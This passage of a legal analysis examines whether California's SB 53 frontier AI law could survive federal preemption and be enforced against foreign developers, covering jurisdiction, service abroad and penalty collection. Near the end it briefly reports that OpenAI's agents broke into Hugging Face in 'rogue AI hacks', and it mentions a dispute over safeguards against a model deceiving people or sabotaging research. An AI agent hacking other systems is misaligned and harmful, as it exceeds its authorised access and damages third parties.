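The task force has to persuade a court that a state law is invalid. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists the Commerce Clause and conflict with federal law among the order's grounds for a challenge. The first case concerned Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April, and the federal government joined later that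 month. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled.

In the Colorado case, the Justice Department objected that the state's law would "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias". SB 53 doesn't regulate what a model tells its users, so the case is of little use in judging SB 53. A federal suit against SB 53 would probably have to rely on the Commerce Clause argument, which *Ross* has weakened for any developer that sells in the state.

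On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this. The statement was still a proposal in late November, and its theory is built around Colorado's rules on bias, so it applies poorly to a disclosure law like SB 53.

None of this treats foreign developers differently, although the administration plainly did not have them in mind. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo quotes the President's view that "United States AI companies must be free to innovate". If the task force got SB 53 struck down entirely, Alibaba would benefit as much as OpenAI. That might make federal lawyers slower to challenge the act's application to foreign companies, where the constitutional argument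 against it is strongest.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by statute, either by displacing SB 53 or by expressly allowing California to cover foreign developers. The dormant Commerce Clause doesn't restrict state laws that Congress has authorised.

| Proposal in 2026 | Which developers it covers | What it would do to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | None specified | Asks Congress to override state AI laws that are too burdensome |
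| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of June | Heaviest duties on those with trained frontier models and over $500 million in annual revenue | Would put state frontier safety laws under federal control for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Those training models above 10^26 operations | Would bar "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
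| FRONTIER Act, rewrite outlined in November | Full text not released | Would override only state laws that are less protective |

The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a framework duty very similar to California's, with audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Critics objected that this was hardly different from abolishing them.

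Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would ban "new" state obligations, and whether SB 53 stays in force could depend on what "new" means. California's existing duties would remain if the word covers only obligations that states create after Congress acts, but the act would override some of them if it covers anything beyond the federal requirements.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would change the ban to "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could keep laws more protective than the federal one. SB 53 requires no independent audits and allows 15 days to report most incidents, so it could be the weaker law if the final bill were stricter on either point. Much would depend on whether courts compared the two laws as a whole or duty by duty.

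Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. A bill would normally still need 60 votes in the Senate and the President's signature.

Published accounts of these bills mention no special rule for foreign developers, but a federal law could still affect them differently from domestic ones. American courts presume that acts of Congress apply only inside the United States, just as California courts presume that state laws apply only inside California. If Congress displaced SB 53 for all developers and replaced it with duties that don't clearly extend abroad, a foreign developer could have fewer duties than it does now. The drafters would therefore be wise to specify which foreign companies they mean to cover.

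### How SB 53 gives way to federal law

Under section 5(e), the act doesn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This adds little, since the Constitution already gives valid federal law priority over state law. But the words "to the extent" help California argue that the rest of the act stays in force if Congress preempts only part of it. If a federal act preempted only the incident reporting rules, developers would still have to produce frameworks.

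The act's definitions could also move closer to federal ones. The Department of Technology must align its yearly recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as the act's purposes allow. If Congress adopted a $1 billion revenue threshold, for example, the department would have good reason to recommend the same figure, though the Legislature could refuse to adopt it.

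Section 5(d) of SB 53 could also favour American companies in practice, because it exempts developers where the act strictly conflicts with their contracts with a federal government entity. If a Pentagon contract forbade an American laboratory to disclose a risk assessment, the clause would excuse the laboratory from disclosing it. A French laboratory bound by the same secrecy terms in a contract with the French defence ministry would not be excused.

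## Could California enforce these duties against a company abroad?

California could probably enforce SB 53 against a foreign developer that sells access to its models in the state and has money or property there. Even a judgment would be nearly worthless against a developer with no customers, staff or assets in the United States. As of late November 2026, the state does not appear to have brought a case under the act against anyone.

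Whether SB 53 covers a foreign developer is a separate question from whether a California court has jurisdiction over it, so a developer can owe duties that no court is able to enforce. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. To collect it, the Attorney General must show both that the act covers the developer and that a California court has jurisdiction, and must then find assets to seize.

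### When a court has power over a foreign company

A court's power over a defendant is called personal jurisdiction, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits it. California lets its courts exercise this power as far as the Constitution allows.

A court with *general* jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped the military government abduct and kill workers. They pointed to the California sales of Daimler's American subsidiary, which made up 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales. The US Supreme Court held that these sales didn't give California courts general jurisdiction over Daimler. A company is normally subject to general jurisdiction only where it is "at home", which means where it is incorporated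 and where it has its principal place of business.

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so Californian courts have general jurisdiction over it. They almost certainly don't have it over Alibaba or Mistral, however much either company sells in California. The worldwide revenue that makes a developer "large" doesn't help the Attorney General establish general jurisdiction.

The state would therefore need *specific* jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected to what the company did in California. The company must have deliberately done business in the state, the claim must "arise out of or relate to" that business, and it must be fair to make the company defend itself there.

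Most of the plaintiffs in *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017) could not meet the second requirement. The drug company had sold almost 187 million Plavix pills in California, for more than $900 million. But 592 of the 678 people suing lived in other states and had not bought or taken the drug in California, so the U.S. Supreme Court held that California courts couldn't hear their claims.

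*Ford v. Montana* (2021) made the requirement easier to meet. Drivers in Montana and Minnesota had accidents in Fords that the company had first sold in other states, and Ford argued that its local sales had not caused the accidents. The Court held that a claim can "relate to" a company's local business without being caused by it. These claims related to Ford's business in Montana and Minnesota because Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same models there.

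### Paid access and the missing framework

The Seoul developer that sells access to its model in California clearly does business there. A claim over its missing framework is less clearly related to those sales, because no customer has complained about the product and the managers who failed to write the framework are in Korea.

The Attorney General could answer that the public would learn from the framework how the developer manages the risks of a model Californians use, so the failure to publish it concerns the same product the company sells in California. That is close to *Ford*, and a court would probably accept the argument.

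The state's argument for jurisdiction is stronger if the court has already read a territorial limit into SB 53. On that reading, the company must publish a framework because it sells in California, so the claim depends on those sales. If the duty applied to every large frontier developer in the world, it would not depend on the sales, and the company could argue that the state's claim was unrelated to its business in California. The Attorney General would therefore be unwise to argue for the widest reading of the act in a case about jurisdiction.

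Claims about models not offered in California are weaker. If the Seoul developer skipped a test on its Korea-only model, a penalty claim would look more like the claims of the out-of-state Plavix patients, because the company's business in California involves a different product.

A company that sells in California is unlikely to avoid a suit there by arguing that it would be unfair. In *Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held it unreasonable to make a Japanese valve maker defend itself in California against a Taiwanese company. But the injured Californian had already settled, and the only remaining dispute was between the two foreign companies over who should pay. California's interest is much greater when the state sues under its own safety law.

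### Free weights

The Hangzhou developer, which gives its weights away, is a harder case. Some older decisions on online businesses would have required evidence that the company had targeted California specifically, rather than the whole world.

*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) rejected that requirement. Brandon Briskin bought sports clothing online from his phone in California. He alleged that Shopify, a Canadian company that processed the payment, had secretly installed tracking software on the phone and used his data to build a profile of him. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, ruled 10–1 that he could sue Shopify in California. It held that a company that knowingly takes data from a device in California has aimed its conduct at the state, even if it would do the same to customers anywhere else.

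The decision helps the Attorney General, but it doesn't settle cases where a developer only offers free model weights for download. Shopify dealt with Briskin's phone directly, knew roughly where it was and made money from the transaction. A developer that uploads files to someone else's website may know only the total number of downloads. But many open-weight developers also run their own chatbots, and a developer that registers users in Los Angeles and collects their conversations looks much more like Shopify.

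*Briskin* also binds only federal courts, and an SB 53 case would normally stay in state court. Foreign companies can often move a suit to federal court because they and the plaintiff are citizens of different places, but a state isn't a citizen for that purpose. A state judge could still find *Briskin* persuasive.

California has already sued out-of-state defendants, including a Florida corporation, over files. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the Attorney General and San Francisco's city attorney sued a group known for sharing designs for 3D-printed guns. The complaint suggests that the Attorney General's office would be willing to sue over downloads, but it can't show that a court would have jurisdiction. The danger from model weights is also harder to prove than the danger from a gun design, which has an obvious use.

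### A subsidiary in California

A Californian subsidiary is subject to the state's courts, but SB 53's duties belong to the developer, so suing a subsidiary that only sells advertising would not enforce them. Under *Daimler*, having that subsidiary doesn't make the parent "at home" in California.

Much depends on what the subsidiary does. If its engineers in San Jose help train the model or its sales staff sell access to it, the parent has chosen to do relevant business in the state through them. But a subsidiary's business may be unrelated to the model. The Korean internet company Naver, which develops the HyperCLOVA X models, bought the Californian second-hand clothing website Poshmark in 2023. If Naver ever became a large frontier developer, a claim that it lacked the required framework would have no connection with Poshmark's clothing sales.

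The Attorney General sometimes names foreign parent companies as defendants. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought under the state's Unfair Competition Law, lists two Korean companies, Hyundai Motor Company and Kia Corporation, along with six American companies in their groups. Carmakers are easier targets than AI laboratories because their products and dealers are throughout the state.

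State-owned developers have an extra defence. Federal law protects foreign states, and companies in which they directly own a majority stake, from most suits in American courts. It makes an exception for commercial activity, which should cover selling access to a model in California. Such a company could still move the case to federal court, which private companies mostly couldn't do.

### Serving the lawsuit abroad

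A case begins when the Attorney General formally delivers the complaint to the company. For most foreign companies, the state would do this through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty under which a central authority in each member country receives foreign court papers and delivers them. For a Chinese company, for example, the state would send a translated complaint to China's Ministry of Justice and wait for the ministry to deliver it. China, Korea and Japan object to delivery by mail, while France allows it.

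The convention covers only "civil or commercial" matters, and it doesn't define that phrase. A foreign authority might object that a government's suit for a penalty is closer to prosecution. It can also refuse a request that it thinks would infringe its country's sovereignty or security, as China could plausibly do in a case about a leading Chinese model.

California may be able to avoid serving papers abroad if the developer has an American subsidiary. The Supreme Court held in *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988) that the Hague Service Convention doesn't apply if state law allows a plaintiff to serve a foreign company inside the United States. In 2009, a California appeals court let a plaintiff serve Yamaha of Japan by delivering the papers to its American subsidiary. This approach would work better against a developer whose American subsidiary sells its models than against Naver, whose American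 subsidiary, Poshmark, doesn't.

### If the company doesn't answer

A foreign developer can appear in court only to argue that the court lacks jurisdiction, without accepting the court's authority over anything else. If it loses that argument, it has to defend the case or accept the result.

The company can also decline to appear in court. If China's authority never confirms delivery, the treaty still lets an American judge enter judgment once at least six months have passed and the state has made every reasonable effort to get a certificate. The company could still challenge this *default judgment* for lack of jurisdiction when California tried to collect.

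Evidence may be a bigger obstacle than procedure. The state would need to show that the developer passed both the compute and revenue thresholds, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training compute. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. An American judge can order a company to produce documents despite such a law and penalise it for refusing, but the threat of a penalty would have little effect on a company that has already decided not to appear in court.

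California may have trouble getting information even from a local company. When the state sued San Francisco-based OpenAI in November 2026, the Attorney General's office complained that the company hadn't answered detailed questions about security incidents, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated.

### Collecting the penalty

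Courts in most countries will not enforce another government's penalties. The US Supreme Court stated this rule in 1825, and American courts still apply it to foreign penalties. Foreign courts are more likely to enforce ordinary business judgments. In 2017, for example, a court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles judgment in a dispute over a sale of shares. That case is of little help to California, because an SB 53 penalty goes to the state and does not compensate anyone.

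The rule can block enforcement even within the United States. American states must normally enforce each other's judgments, but an old exception covers penalties. Nevada's Supreme Court relied on it in 2011 when it refused to enforce a judgment, including penalties, that the city of Oakland had won over an illegal billboard. California might therefore find it harder to collect a penalty from a foreign developer's data centre in Nevada or Texas than from one in Sacramento.

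That leaves property in California. The state could take money from the company's bank accounts there, seize its servers or collect debts that Californian businesses owe the company. App stores could be a significant source of money, because Apple and Google are both based in California, collect customers' payments and pass on the developer's share. A court might order them to pay that share to the state.

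A subsidiary's bank account belongs to the subsidiary, so the state normally can't take money from it to pay the parent's penalty. The parent does own its shares in the subsidiary, but seizing them is slower and may require help from another state's courts.

Penalties are hardest to collect from developers of free models. If an American company downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, it owes the developer nothing, so the state has no debt to seize. The developer of a popular model can therefore have many thousands of users in California but no money there.

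### How large a penalty could be

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose the Seoul developer has $700 million in revenue and ignores the act for a year. It publishes no framework, releases two models without transparency reports and misses four quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. The table shows the maximum penalty under three ways of counting. It also compares that penalty with Alibaba's revenue of $137 billion, to show how it would affect a group of that size that did the same.

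| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty | Share of $700 million | Share of $137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each duty the company broke | 3 | $3 million | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| One for each missing document | 7 | $7 million | 1% | 0.005% |
| One for each day without a framework, ignoring the other documents | 365 | $365 million | 52% | 0.3% |

Counting each missing document as a separate violation seems most natural, since the act penalises a failure to publish or transmit a document and its penalty clause doesn't mention days. New York's law does set a daily penalty for failing to file its disclosure statement, which shows that legislators can specify one when they want it.

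The Attorney General could point to how California courts have counted violations under other laws. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. Counting this way could raise the penalty if a developer repeated a false statement about its safety practices many times, but it would be hard to apply to a single document that the company never wrote. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would also probably prevent a penalty of half a small developer's revenue.

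California law also normally gives the state only one year to sue for a statutory penalty, although a company that continues to withhold a framework is arguably still breaking the law every day.

Under the more likely counts of violations, the penalties would be trivial for a group like Alibaba. It would probably care more about the publicity or what an American customer's lawyers would say.

### Pressure without a penalty

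The Attorney General could add a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices, including violations of other statutes. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but a judge can also order a company to change its behaviour. An order to stop selling a model in California until the developer publishes its framework could cost the developer far more than any likely SB 53 penalty.

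The Unfair Competition Law might also reach frontier developers below $500 million in revenue, which SB 53's own penalty doesn't cover. They could reasonably object that the Legislature deliberately spared them, but that objection is stronger against a penalty than against an order to publish a report they already have to publish. Using the Unfair Competition Law wouldn't extend California's reach abroad, because the presumption against extraterritoriality applies to that law too, as *Sullivan* showed.

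American cloud companies can also put pressure on foreign developers. Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, has offered models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. SB 53 puts no duty on a company that merely hosts someone else's model, so the state couldn't fine Amazon for a developer's missing framework. But a court order can bind those who knowingly help a defendant disobey it, and a cloud company might drop a model well before a court issued one. Large customers could also demand a framework before buying.

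This pressure affects some companies much more than others. Mistral has an office in Palo Alto and wants American business customers, so it has good reason to comply if the act ever covers it. A developer that gives away its weights and earns its money in China has much less to lose.

### What California has done so far

The best-known allegation under SB 53 is against an American company, OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that, given this rating, the framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not added them.

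OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model couldn't. It admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute shows how much work it takes to enforce a framework. People disagreed about what the company had promised even though everyone could read its framework and the model's safety report, both in English. A similar case against a developer in Hangzhou might depend on internal test records in Chinese that the state has no practical way to obtain.

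OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. That fits the act's definitions, which require actual harm, such as death or injury, for most kinds of critical safety incident. The state opened a formal investigation anyway and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

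Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The state is seeking court orders, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 for each violation, but not SB 53's much larger penalty. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

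The state's other known targets are also American. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the Attorney General as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. In January, he opened an investigation into sexual images made with xAI's Grok. It makes sense to start with companies that are nearby and have certainly trained very large models, but none of these cases tests whether a foreign developer can resist a California court.

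The office is at least gaining expertise. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires could help estimate a foreign model's training compute from public evidence.

California may soon seek more than documents from AI developers. In the week of the OpenAI suit, Governor Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which included independent audits, a 48-hour limit for reporting critical incidents and a state power to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These are proposals, and legislators can't introduce bills until December. A shutdown order would be even harder to enforce abroad than a penalty. California could have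 a model switched off in a data centre within the state, but it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to shut down a model running in China.

### Frameworks that foreign developers have published

No foreign developer appears to have published a framework that cites SB 53. Several have published similar documents, mostly because of promises made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies, including Mistral, Naver and Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The table includes Anthropic's document for comparison.

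| Developer | Document or commitment | Was it made for SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, United States | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Yes |
| Naver, Korea | AI Safety Framework, June 2024 | No, it is older than the act |
| Cohere, Canada | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 | No, it is older than the bill's framework duty |
| G42, United Arab Emirates | Frontier AI Safety Framework, February 2025 | No, it is older than the bill's framework duty |
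| Mistral, France | Signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | No, it concerns European law |
| Zhipu, China | Signed the Seoul commitments, 2024 | No, they are voluntary |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, China | No framework citing SB 53 appears to be public | – |

None of these gaps is evidence that a company has broken the law, since probably no foreign developer has crossed the compute threshold.

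A framework can satisfy SB 53 without mentioning it. If the act ever covered Mistral, the company could use a document written for the European Union, as long as it covered SB 53's ten subjects and Mistral published it. The European code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but in some cases lets them publish only a summary, which might not be detailed enough for California.

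A foreign developer that isn't sure whether the act covers it has reason to hesitate before publishing a framework for California, because the state can penalise it for breaking the framework's promises if it turns out to be a large frontier developer. Published promises are also much easier to check than an unpublished compute total. The developer could state in the framework that it doesn't accept that SB 53 applies to it. That would help it contest coverage later, but it wouldn't excuse a false statement or a broken promise if a court decided the act applied.
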